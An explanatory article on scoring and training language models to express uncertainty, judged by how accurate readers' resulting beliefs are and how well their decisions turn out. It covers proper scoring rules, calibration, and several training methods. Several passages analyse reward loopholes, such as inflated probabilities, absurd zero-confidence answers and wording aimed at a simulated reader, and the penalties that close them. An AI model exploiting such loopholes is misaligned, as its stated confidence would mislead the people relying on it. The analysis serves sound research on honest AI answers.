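# Judging how AI text communicates uncertainty by readers' beliefs and decisions

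## How a text can be scored through its reader

Reader-based evaluation judges how well a text conveys uncertainty by how accurate readers' probabilities are after reading it and how well their decisions turn out. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model can write that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, that it is probably safe, or that the evidence is thin, and each wording will leave a reader with a different idea of the risk. Models also make mistakes, which often read as fluently and firmly as correct answers, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little besides the wording to go by.

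Most of the tools come from weather forecasting, where people have long graded statements such as "60% chance of rain". In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) separated three senses in which a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own judgement (consistency), match the weather that follows (quality), or benefit people who use it to make decisions (value). A forecast or a hedge in an AI answer may do well in one sense and badly in another.

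### From query to payoff

Suppose a doctor asks a model to write a clinical note about a patient. She later has to choose a treatment, and the right choice depends on which condition the patient has. After reading the note, she thinks there is a 20% chance of Condition A and an 80% chance of Condition B, and picks the treatment that looks best given those probabilities. The patient in fact has one of the two conditions, and the treatment goes well or badly.

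*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this sequence formally. A user sends a query q, and the language model returns a text z. Later, the user meets a related question x, whose true answer is y. The reader is a function f that takes the question and the text and returns a probability for each possible answer, written f(x, z). The reader then chooses an action a and suffers a loss L(a, y), a payoff with the sign reversed.

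The induced belief is the probability a reader gives to a claim after reading the text. The reader may be a person or a simulated reader, which is a second language model that stands in for a person during training or testing. If "likely" leaves one person at 0.6 and another at 0.85, the same sentence gets two different scores, so the score depends on both the text and the reader. Band and colleagues therefore define linguistic calibration, their term for text that gives its readers calibrated forecasts, relative to a particular reader.

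A reader's best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under her own probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it makes sense whenever p is at least 0.1. A reader with a larger loss from carrying it on a dry day, and the same loss from getting wet, would need a higher chance of rain to carry it.

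The model of Band and colleagues assumes that once the question is fixed, the text has no influence on the answer. That is reasonable for a diagnosis or a date of birth, but it fails for a text that tells depositors their bank is probably about to collapse, since readers who believe it may cause the collapse.

In principle, a text could be scored by its readers' actual losses, without using their beliefs. Band and colleagues point out that such data are hard to collect, because someone would have to connect what a user learned to a later decision and then trace the result back to the text. Many metrics therefore compare the induced belief with the truth. Others go on to calculate the payoff, but for a decision that the researcher has specified. Both kinds require choosing which reader f stands for, and the payoff metrics also require choosing L.

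### Checking the claims, or checking the model's confidence

The most common way to grade an AI answer is to compare each claim with the facts and mark it right or wrong, without considering the reader. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this rule a model should always guess, because a guess might earn a point and abstaining never does. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same incentive in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving its outputs numerical rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

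Truth checking measures how much a model gets right, and careful phrasing is no substitute for being right. But it scores "He was born in 1961" the same as "He may have been born in 1961, though I'm not sure", even though the two should affect someone filling in a legal form quite differently.

Another approach compares the words with the model's internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure that confidence by putting the same question to the model again, 20 times, and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the original one. They then estimate the decisiveness of the wording, which they define as the probability that someone would give the claim judging purely from the response. The faithfulness of a response is

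faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

If 8 of the 20 new answers contradict the claim, confidence is 0.6. A sentence that readers would take as expressing 0.95 confidence then has a faithfulness of 0.65. Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4, on a version of this measure that gives 0.5 to a model that always answers firmly. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Instructions to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70.

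By this definition, decisiveness is a belief induced in a reader, so the formula already includes a reader. However, it compares that belief with the model's own consistency rather than with the facts. If a model gives the same wrong birth year all 20 times, its confidence is 1, and a firm statement of the wrong year counts as perfectly faithful.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue for faithfulness because it is attainable. A model may lack the information needed to identify which of its answers are false, but its confidence can be computed from the model itself. That is a good reason to train for faithfulness but a weaker reason to evaluate by it, at least from the reader's side, because the reader's payoff depends on the actual birth year. Faithful wording gives the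 reader the model's confidence, including any error in it.

### Scoring a probability

Once a text has produced an induced belief, the belief can be graded like a weather forecast. Let q be the probability the reader gives to a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The two standard scores are:

- the Brier score, (q − y)², where lower is better;
- the log score, which is ln q for a true claim and ln(1 − q) for a false one, where higher is better.

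A reader who assigns a claim a probability of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. The corresponding log scores are about −0.05 and −3.00. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the log score falls without limit as a reader approaches certainty in a false claim.

Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea to Good in 1952 or earlier.

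The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let p be the true probability and q the reported one. With probability p the claim is true and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is false and the score is q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when q = p.

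A reasonable-looking score can fail this test. One example is the plain distance |q − y|, where lower is better. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, reporting 0.7 gives an expected distance of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives 0.30, so exaggerating gives a better score. Scores can also be proper without being strictly proper. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists misclassification error as an example. It depends only on whether q fell on the right side of one half, so 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

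In forecasting, a proper score gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Reader-based evaluation scores the text instead, so the reader has no reason to misreport a belief. The expected score is best when the wording leads the reader to assign the claim its true probability, p, and different readers may need different wording to get there. A claim about a settled fact, such as a birth year, is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain about it. In that case, p is best understood as the share of true claims among those that look the same on the information available.

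The choice between two strictly proper scores matters more when the model also chooses which claim to make. Damani and colleagues train models on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. An answer with probability p of being correct and a stated confidence of p then earns p² on average, so the answer most likely to be correct also has the highest expected reward. If the log score replaces the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being correct and an honest stated confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. The model would then earn more by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns exactly 0.

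### Calibration and resolution

A set of beliefs is calibrated if, among the claims that readers put at 70%, 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far beliefs depart from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between the share of true claims and the average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

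ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) · |share trueₖ − average confidenceₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k and n is the total number of claims. Damani and colleagues use ten groups. ECE is easy to interpret, but small changes in beliefs can change it a lot. Gopalan and Hu show this with two claims, one true and one false. If both are given a probability of 0.5, the exact ECE, which groups only identical beliefs, is 0. If the false claim is instead given 0.499 and the true one 0.501, the exact ECE rises to 0.499, although the beliefs have hardly changed and have, if anything, improved. Using wider groups does not fix this, because the result can then alternate between 0 and almost one half depending on whether the number of groups is odd or even.

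Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything about individual claims. Someone who knows that 80% of a model's claims are true can assign 0.8 to every one. What is missing is resolution, the degree to which the probabilities separate cases that turn out true from cases that turn out false. (Computer scientists often say discrimination.) The Brier score combines the two, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the usual breakdown. If xₖ is the belief in group k, ȳₖ the share of true claims in that group and ȳ the share overall, then

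Brier = Σ (nₖ / n)(xₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / n)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is the calibration error, now squared, and the second is resolution, which lowers the score. The remaining term depends only on how many claims are true, so the wording cannot affect it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the same kind of split from the Brier score to other strictly proper scores.

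In practice, confidence scores can do well on one of the two qualities and much worse on the other. Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They extracted its confidence in several ways, including a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations and the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

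| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Average word probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The classifier is much better calibrated than the word probabilities, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Assigning 0.63 to every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, slightly better than the classifier's. The word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they are far too high.

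### Acting on a claim

Turning beliefs into payoffs requires a decision, and a very simple one is enough for most purposes. A reader either acts on a claim or does not. Acting gains 1 if the claim is true and loses t/(1 − t) if it is false, where t, a number between 0 and 1, is the action threshold. Not acting gives 0 either way.

If the claim has probability p, acting pays on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

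This is at least zero when p(1 − t) ≥ (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p ≥ t. The threshold is therefore the lowest probability at which acting is worth the risk. With t = 0.5 a mistake loses as much as a success gains, with t = 0.75 it loses three times as much, and with t = 0.9 nine times as much. Repeating a restaurant recommendation has a low t, while taking a drug because a chatbot called it safe should have a high one.

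*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same payoffs as a marking scheme for AI systems. (It misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.) In that scheme, the model decides whether to answer or say "I don't know", and is told t in advance in its instructions. Here the reader makes the decision, and the writer may not know t.

Medical statisticians use the same weighting in net benefit, which counts correctly treated patients and subtracts unnecessary treatments multiplied by t/(1 − t). *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a patient whose threshold for wanting treatment is a 5% risk of disease in effect judges an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

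The payoff from this decision is a proper score for the reader's belief, since no belief has a higher expected payoff than the true probability. It is not strictly proper, because beliefs on the same side of the threshold t lead to the same decision. With t = 0.85, the reader's decision changes when their belief moves from 0.84 to 0.86, but not when it moves from 0.2 to 0.8.

### One hundred claims in three wordings

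Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 80 of them true, and could word them in three ways. A flat text states every claim firmly, and readers give each one a 0.95 probability of being true. A uniformly hedged text puts "probably" on every claim, and readers give each one 0.8. A selectively hedged text states 50 claims with some confidence, and readers give each of these 0.9; 45 of them are true. It marks the other 50 as doubtful, and readers give each of those 0.7; 35 of them are true.

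| Text | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Log score | Mean payoff, t = 0.5 | Mean payoff, t = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1825 | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.33 |
| Uniformly hedged | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Selectively hedged | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.47 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

All three texts score 80 out of 100 on a truth check. If the model's internal confidence were 0.95 throughout, the flat text would also be perfectly faithful.

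At t = 0.5, every belief in the example is above the threshold, so readers of all three texts act on all 100 claims, gaining 80 and losing 20, a net gain of 0.60 per claim. At t = 0.85, acting on a false claim loses 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Readers of the flat text still act on everything, gaining 80 and losing about 113. Readers of the uniformly hedged text believe each claim at 0.8, which is below the threshold, so they never act. Readers of the selectively hedged text act only on the 50 confident claims, gaining 45 and losing about 28, a net gain of 0.17 per claim across all 100.

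The uniformly hedged text has a perfect ECE, but at this threshold it is worth the same as no text, so calibration alone does not make a text useful. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that gives the true probability in every case. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated. By that standard, the selective hedges are better.

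They may also be hard to produce. Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, within the range they found reported for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. A reader who filtered the claims by the same confidence signal would lose the same share of correct ones.

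A text's usefulness also depends on the reader's threshold for acting. The selectively hedged text gives readers a higher payoff than the uniformly hedged one only for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Below 0.7, readers of both texts act on every claim, and above 0.9 they act on none. The flat text does worse than the uniformly hedged one only between 0.8 and 0.95. The Brier and log scores rank the three texts in a fixed order without a specified threshold because each score implicitly gives some weight to every threshold, but a particular reader has only one. A reader with t = 0.92 gains nothing from the selective hedges, since neither group of claims reaches her threshold, and she loses 1.50 per claim if she trusts the flat text.

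## Training long answers on the accuracy of a reader's forecasts

A score that grades finished texts can also be used to train the model that writes them. A model rewarded when its readers arrive at accurate probabilities should gradually learn to word its answers so that they do. Band and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They focused on paragraph-length answers, which make many claims with different degrees of support, so no single confidence figure fits the whole text.

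### Calibration with respect to a reader

A model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader f if the forecasts f(x, z) that the reader makes from the model's texts are calibrated. The definition has three versions, which differ in how much of the forecast has to match the facts. Suppose a doctor reads clinical notes and divides her probability among Conditions A, B and C.

- Distribution calibration concerns the whole forecast. Among all the cases in which she arrives at 20% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C, the three conditions must occur in those proportions.
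- Classwise calibration takes one answer at a time. Among all the cases in which she gives A 20%, however she divides the rest, 20% must be A, and likewise for every other answer and probability.
- Confidence calibration concerns only the answer she thinks most likely. Among all the cases in which her top answer has 50%, it must be right half the time.

The experiments measure confidence calibration, so they do not check the probabilities of the less likely answers.

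The definition assumes that, given the question, the true answer does not depend on the query or the text (Y ⊥ (Q, Z) | X). This excludes texts that change the facts they describe. Statistical independence also means that the text carries no extra information about the answer once the question is fixed. A good clinical note violates this if the question is "What does the patient have?" and could refer to any patient, because the note does carry such information. The assumption therefore fits questions that are specific enough to settle the answer on their own, such as trivia questions. For these, the true distribution puts all its probability on one answer, and a reader could match it every time only if the model had no gaps in its knowledge. For a model with gaps, calibration is still a possible goal, meaning that readers who are 70% sure are right 70% of the time.

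### Teaching the model to write confidence statements

Training requires a query, a text, a later question and its answer. Band and colleagues took questions and answers from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, and used a language model to turn each question into a request for a paragraph. For example, a question about which classic book has a boy hiding in an apple barrel becomes a request to write about that book. The model being trained is given only the request, and the reader is later asked to forecast the answer to the original question.

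This is a convenient substitute for real use, but it is easier because the request contains nearly the whole question, so the paragraph almost always addresses it. In real use, someone who reads about a medicine may later need a detail that the paragraph mentions only in passing. The researchers suggest that future work collect questions closer to those people face when making decisions.

An ordinary model rarely writes "I estimate a 30% chance", so the researchers first trained Llama 2 7B on examples, a step they call summary distillation. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight paragraphs from Llama. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, then merged the eight into one and added confidence statements according to how often each claim appeared. For example, a book named in nearly all the samples got a high probability, and one named only once got a low probability. Some of the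 statements were percentages and others were phrases such as "I am fairly sure". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the requests and merged paragraphs so that it could write such a paragraph in one attempt.

The distilled model's hedges reflect how consistently the original model answers, much like the confidence measure that Yona and colleagues use for faithfulness. They have the same weakness, because if all eight samples contain the same mistake, the merged paragraph states it confidently. Training doesn't use the correct answers until the next step.

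### Rewarding the reader's forecast

The second step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph z, a reader makes a forecast, and the model's reward is the log score of that forecast:

reward = ln f(x, z)_y,

where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer y.

One test question asks what Hiram Percy Maxim, the inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns (the silencer). The fully trained model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who adopts those numbers gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25, for a reward of about −1.39. A comparison model, trained only to be factual, firmly credited him with the Maxim machine gun. A reader who believes that gives the silencer zero probability, for a log score of minus infinity. In training, the researchers raised any such probability to 0.0001, so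 the lowest possible log score was about −9.2. A truth check on the best guess would mark both paragraphs wrong, but the first gets a better log score because it gave the silencer some probability.

This setup also prevents a model from exploiting the log score by making absurd claims with zero confidence. The question comes from outside the model's text, and the reward depends on the probability assigned to the true answer, so suggesting something absurd and giving it zero probability adds no reward.

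### The surrogate reader

Reinforcement learning needs a forecast for every paragraph the model writes, and this run had 1,500 steps with a batch size of 512. Human readers would be far too slow, and even Claude would be expensive. Band and colleagues therefore trained smaller models to imitate the forecasts of a simulated reader based on Claude. They call the result a surrogate reader, and it works in two parts:

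1. The first part takes the question and the paragraph and lists every answer the paragraph offers.
2. The second part takes the answers one at a time and estimates the probability that a reader would give each. Any answer not on the list gets zero.

Because the second part handles each answer separately, the probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that led the surrogate to assign every candidate a probability of 1 would always earn the top reward, so long as the right answer was among them. The researchers closed this gap with a penalty:

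reward = ln f(x, z)_y − λ · |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′|,

where the sum runs over all answers y′ and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty for probabilities that add up to more than 1 must be large enough that inflating them lowers the score. Suppose two answers are equally likely. A forecast that gives each a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. A forecast that gives each a probability of 1 scores ln 1 = 0, minus a penalty of λ because the probabilities add up to 2. This inflated forecast scores higher than the honest one if λ = 0.5 (−0.5), but lower if λ = 2 (−2).

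More generally, suppose the probabilities add up to S. Such a forecast can gain at most ln S over the honest one in expected log score, and when S is above 1 the penalty is λ(S − 1). For totals just above 1, ln S is almost equal to S − 1, so slight inflation raises the expected reward whenever λ is below 1 and more than one answer is possible. When λ is 1 or more, the penalty for any total above 1 is larger than the gain. A total below 1 lowers the expected log score and is also penalized. Band and colleagues prove that the full reward is strictly proper for every λ above 1, and they used λ = 5.

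The penalty also discourages abstention. If a paragraph offers no answer, the surrogate's probabilities add up to 0. By the formula, the reward then includes about −9.2 for missing the truth and a further −5 for the missing total, which is worse than the reward for a firm wrong answer. The evaluation is nearly as severe because it treats a paragraph with no answer as a wrong answer given with full confidence. The researchers chose this as the most conservative treatment of paragraphs that miss the question. They also consider abstention unhelpful because it leaves the reader without candidates or probabilities. However, "I don't know" is much better than a confident mistake for a reader with a high action threshold.

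A second penalty guards against a different problem. The surrogate only imitates a reader, and with enough practice a model may find wording that the surrogate scores highly but that would not help anyone else. The researchers therefore subtract

β · ln [π_new(z | q) / π_start(z | q)],

which compares how likely the new model and the distilled model are to write the paragraph z in response to the query q. This term, known as a KL penalty, grows as the model drifts towards text that it would not have written at the start. They set β to 0.1.

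### Results on questions and biographies

The main comparison model also started from Llama 2 7B and trained on the same sets of questions. It skipped summary distillation, learning first from ordinary paragraphs without confidence statements and then from a reward that depended only on whether its paragraph gave the right answer. After training, all the models wrote paragraphs for new TriviaQA questions and for three other sets: Jeopardy (from the television quiz), SciQ (science exams) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). They also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task none of them had trained on. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE. On the question sets, accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right, and ECE compares the reader's probability for that answer with how often it was right.

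| Test | Reader | Trained for factuality | Distillation only | Distillation, then reader reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA | Human | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | Simulated | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ | Simulated | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ | Simulated | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
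| Biographies | Simulated | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The fully trained model has a much lower ECE than the factuality-trained one on every test, with similar or better accuracy. But much of the gap in ECE comes from how the researchers scored the factuality-trained model. Since it does not write confidence statements, they set the simulated reader's confidence in its answers to 1, which makes its ECE equal to 1 minus its accuracy. This is reasonable for a reader who believes whatever a text states firmly, but it means that any model that never hedges will look worse calibrated the more errors it makes.

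The comparison between the last two columns is more informative, because both models hedge. On TriviaQA, distillation lowers ECE from 0.367 to 0.166, and the reader-based reward then lowers it to 0.108 and raises accuracy by almost four points. The reward also helps on all the other tests. The gain is less certain with human readers, because the 95% confidence intervals for ECE overlap (0.135 to 0.192 before the reward and 0.091 to 0.145 after it).

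Calibration did not require a strong model. GPT-4, the leading OpenAI model at the time, answered about 80% of a smaller TriviaQA sample correctly. Given eight examples of merged, hedged paragraphs to follow, it had an ECE of 0.119, about the same as the much weaker Llama model. These 2024 figures are for models that newer ones have since overtaken, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems hedge.

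The method worked less well on unfamiliar subjects. On BioASQ, the reader's top answer was right 38.9% of the time, and ECE was 0.342. If the reader was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 73%. A model that attached "39% likely" to every answer would have had a far lower ECE.

Claude split each biography into separate claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also assigned each claim a probability, using a table of common phrases and their usual meanings to interpret hedges. The researchers were surprised that even the distilled model was more accurate than the factuality-trained one. They attribute this to vaguer claims, which still count as correct. Checking claims one by one does not penalise a text for saying little, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving out useful detail.

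### Which reader the experiments used

Band and colleagues told both the simulated and the human readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. They wanted to study users who rely heavily on the model, and without this rule a reader who knew the book with the apple barrel would answer correctly whatever the paragraph said. But the rule makes f an unusual reader who believes the text completely and has no other information. Other readers may discount a confident mistake because they have relevant knowledge, or a correct answer because they distrust chatbots.

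The human readers were crowdworkers who saw the correct answer along with the question and the paragraph, so they were not forecasting. They recorded the highest probability the paragraph supported for any answer, and whether that answer was right. They were told to take the paragraph literally. The results show that people can extract the intended confidence from the text, but not what someone who didn't know the answer would come to believe.

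The selection of workers narrowed the range of readers further. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 gave the expected responses, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second test. They later dropped five whose judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's. This removed people who read differently from Claude, so the similarity between the human and simulated results is weaker evidence than it appears, although some such check is normal in crowdwork because people can become careless. Even after this selection, the correlation between human and Claude confidence for the fully trained model was only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between crowdworkers in a small sample.

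Claude also produced the forecasts that the surrogate learned to imitate, acted as the reader when the researchers chose which version of the trained model to keep, and served as the simulated reader in the final tests. A model could do well under these conditions partly by learning to write for Claude. The human results make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement. However, most of the confidence statements about the answers were percentages, which nearly any reader would interpret the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and leave the harder question of how people understand ambiguous phrases to later work.

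### Why the evaluation used ECE

Band and colleagues trained the model on the log score but evaluated it with expected calibration error (ECE). They rejected the log score for evaluation because a reader can give the true answer a probability of zero, and one such case makes the average log loss infinite. To support using ECE, they cited a theorem that connects calibration to good decisions.

Their argument rules out the log score but not every proper score. The Brier score stays finite when a reader is certain and wrong, and it rewards resolution as well as calibration. They could also have used the log score with the minimum probability of 0.0001 from training, although the result would then depend heavily on that minimum. ECE also considers only the top answer. In the Maxim example, the 25% for the silencer improves the training reward but does not affect ECE.

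A more serious problem is that ECE can be perfect when every answer carries the same confidence. The researchers raise this objection and respond with reliability diagrams, which plot readers' average confidence against accuracy for each group of answers. A model that always gave the same confidence would appear as a single point. On TriviaQA, the trained model's points cover a wide range and stay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, for both human and simulated readers.

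This is a good answer to the objection, since beliefs that vary and remain calibrated must have some resolution. It does not show how much resolution they have, because that depends on how many answers fall in each group. If nine answers in ten were at 65% and the rest were spread over other levels, the diagram could still have a point at every level. A Brier score or an AUROC would have made the models easier to compare.

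### Later systems

Several later systems also reward accurate confidence, but they differ in where the probability comes from and what they compare it with.

| System | Source of the probability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic calibration (2024) | A reader's forecast after reading the text | The true answer to a later question |
| CalibRAG (2024) | A separate predictor, whose number appears beside the text | Whether a simulated reader answers correctly |
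| LoVeC (2025) | A number the model prints after each sentence | A fact-checker's rating of the sentence |
| CURE (2026) | A number the model prints with each claim | A fact-checker's verdict on the claim |

CalibRAG predicts whether a reader will answer correctly, whereas the earlier method scored the reader's own forecasts. It is a system for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. In *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier method for requiring three fine-tuned models, using a form of reinforcement learning that can be unstable, and not applying directly to retrieved documents. They trained a predictor to estimate, from a query and a document, how likely a user is to reach the right answer with guidance based on that document.

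To produce CalibRAG's training data, a language model wrote guidance from each document and a simulated user answered the question ten times. The predictor's target was the share of correct answers, so seven correct answers gave a target of 0.7. The predictor was trained to minimise log loss. In use, CalibRAG retrieves 20 documents, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of leading to a correct answer, writes guidance from it, and shows the user both the guidance and the prediction.

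On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Jang and colleagues compared CalibRAG with a model fine-tuned to state its own confidence as a number. With keyword search, CalibRAG had a lower ECE (0.060 against 0.192) and a lower Brier score (0.198 against 0.229), and it led to more correct answers (42.7% against 34.4%). Predicting CalibRAG's average accuracy for every case would give a Brier score of about 0.245, so its predictions separate good guidance from bad. The same calculation for the other model gives about 0.226, slightly better than its actual score. Better choice of documents does not explain all of the improvement, because on WebQA, another question set, CalibRAG without document reordering still had an ECE of 0.078, against 0.193 for the model that states its confidence.

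The study had no human participants, and its simulated user is only a rough stand-in for a person. Jang and colleagues vary the user's sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model's answers more or less random, and treat it as a measure of traits such as risk tolerance. But a cautious person requires a higher probability before acting, which is different from giving less random answers. The training data also don't match how the system is used. The simulated user saw only the question and the guidance when the researchers created the data, whereas in use, the user also sees the predicted chance of success and may reject the guidance because of it.

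LoVeC and CURE do not use a reader in training. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to print a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, with a reward based on the log score of that number against a fact-checker's rating. They left linguistic calibration out of their comparisons because, they argued, hedges in ordinary language do not suit automated measurement. A simulated reader had already made such measurement possible, though it took extra computation. Their comparisons therefore don't show whether numbers or hedges serve readers better.

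Their results illustrate the difference between calibration and resolution. On questions about people, places and things drawn from chatbot conversations, the researchers compared several ways of rating the same fixed sentences:

| Method | Brier score | Rank correlation with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model for a number | 0.108 | 0.09 |
| LUQ, which compares repeated samples | 0.145 | 0.57 |
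| LoVeC | 0.057 | 0.57 |

The untrained model has a better Brier score than LUQ, although its numbers barely distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. LoVeC ranks the sentences about as well as LUQ, so its advantage over LUQ comes mainly from better calibration. It is also about 20 times faster because it does not need repeated samples.

When LoVeC writes its own text, the log score again has a loophole. A false sentence marked with confidence 0 gets the same reward as a true sentence marked with confidence 10, so the confidence reward alone gives the model no incentive to write the true one. Zhang and colleagues accept this as part of the design because they want the model to flag its mistakes. They add smaller rewards for informativeness and format, and report that the models' answers were as long and as accurate after training as before.

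Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train accuracy and calibration separately. Their system, CURE, breaks an answer into individual claims and gives each a probability. It first learns to prefer corrected probabilities for the same claims, and then learns to make more accurate claims, using a training signal that does not apply to the probabilities. When they tried to train for both goals at once, the model drifted towards high confidence in everything. Band and colleagues had improved both accuracy and calibration with a single reward, but their model could not choose which question its reader would face.

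CURE raised accuracy, though its confidence estimates did not always improve. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% for the original model to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189 and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268. On FactBench, which covers a broader set of requests, ECE improved from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67.

Scoring a printed number gives the same result as scoring a reader's belief only if a reader who sees "0.7" comes to believe the claim with probability 0.7. The crowdworkers who extracted percentages from paragraphs read in much this literal way, so in practice the reader-based and number-based experiments are more similar than their definitions suggest. The difference would matter more for answers hedged in ordinary words.

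Before writing the final answer, CURE also removes every claim whose probability falls below a cutoff. It prints the probabilities of the remaining claims. The cutoff works like an action threshold, but it is the same for every reader. A reader looking for leads may want a claim with a 40% chance of being true, and a high cutoff would remove it before she could decide whether to check it.

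## Training answers on whether a listener accepts them

CURE deletes doubtful claims before a reader can judge them. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) leaves them in and scores the reader's judgement. One model, the speaker, answers questions, and a simulated reader, the listener, accepts or rejects each answer, whereas the reader in Band and colleagues' method gave a probability for every possible answer. The speaker does well if the listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

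### From a response to a verdict

The researchers built their training data from 10,000 TriviaQA questions, in four steps:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each question ten times in one or two sentences. The prompt asked for wording that reflected its confidence and its reasons.
2. A further prompt extracted the short answer from each response, and the researchers checked it against the answer key.
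3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, read the response and replied "yes" or "no" when asked whether it would accept the answer. The probability of "yes" is the acceptance probability, P.
4. A response with P above 0.66 counted as accepted, and any other as rejected.

They then compared responses to the same question using this order of outcomes:

accept a right answer = reject a wrong answer > reject a right answer > accept a wrong answer.

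The order says which mistake is worse but not by how much. Suppose the two best outcomes are worth 1, rejecting a right answer is worth r, and accepting a wrong one is worth w, with 1 > r > w. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it pays p + (1 − p)w on average and rejecting it pays pr + (1 − p). Accepting is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − w) / [(1 − w) + (1 − r)].

The right-hand side is the listener's action threshold. This threshold must be above one half because w is below r, but the order allows any value between one half and 1. With r = 0, the threshold is 0.6 when w = −0.5 and about 0.95 when w = −19.

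The cutoff of 0.66 is the median of P across the training data, so about half of the responses count as accepted, whatever their accuracy. A median cutoff would still reject about half of a stronger speaker's answers, even if 90% of them were right. The cutoff also depends on the listener, and it was much higher when the researchers used Meta's Llama3-8B.

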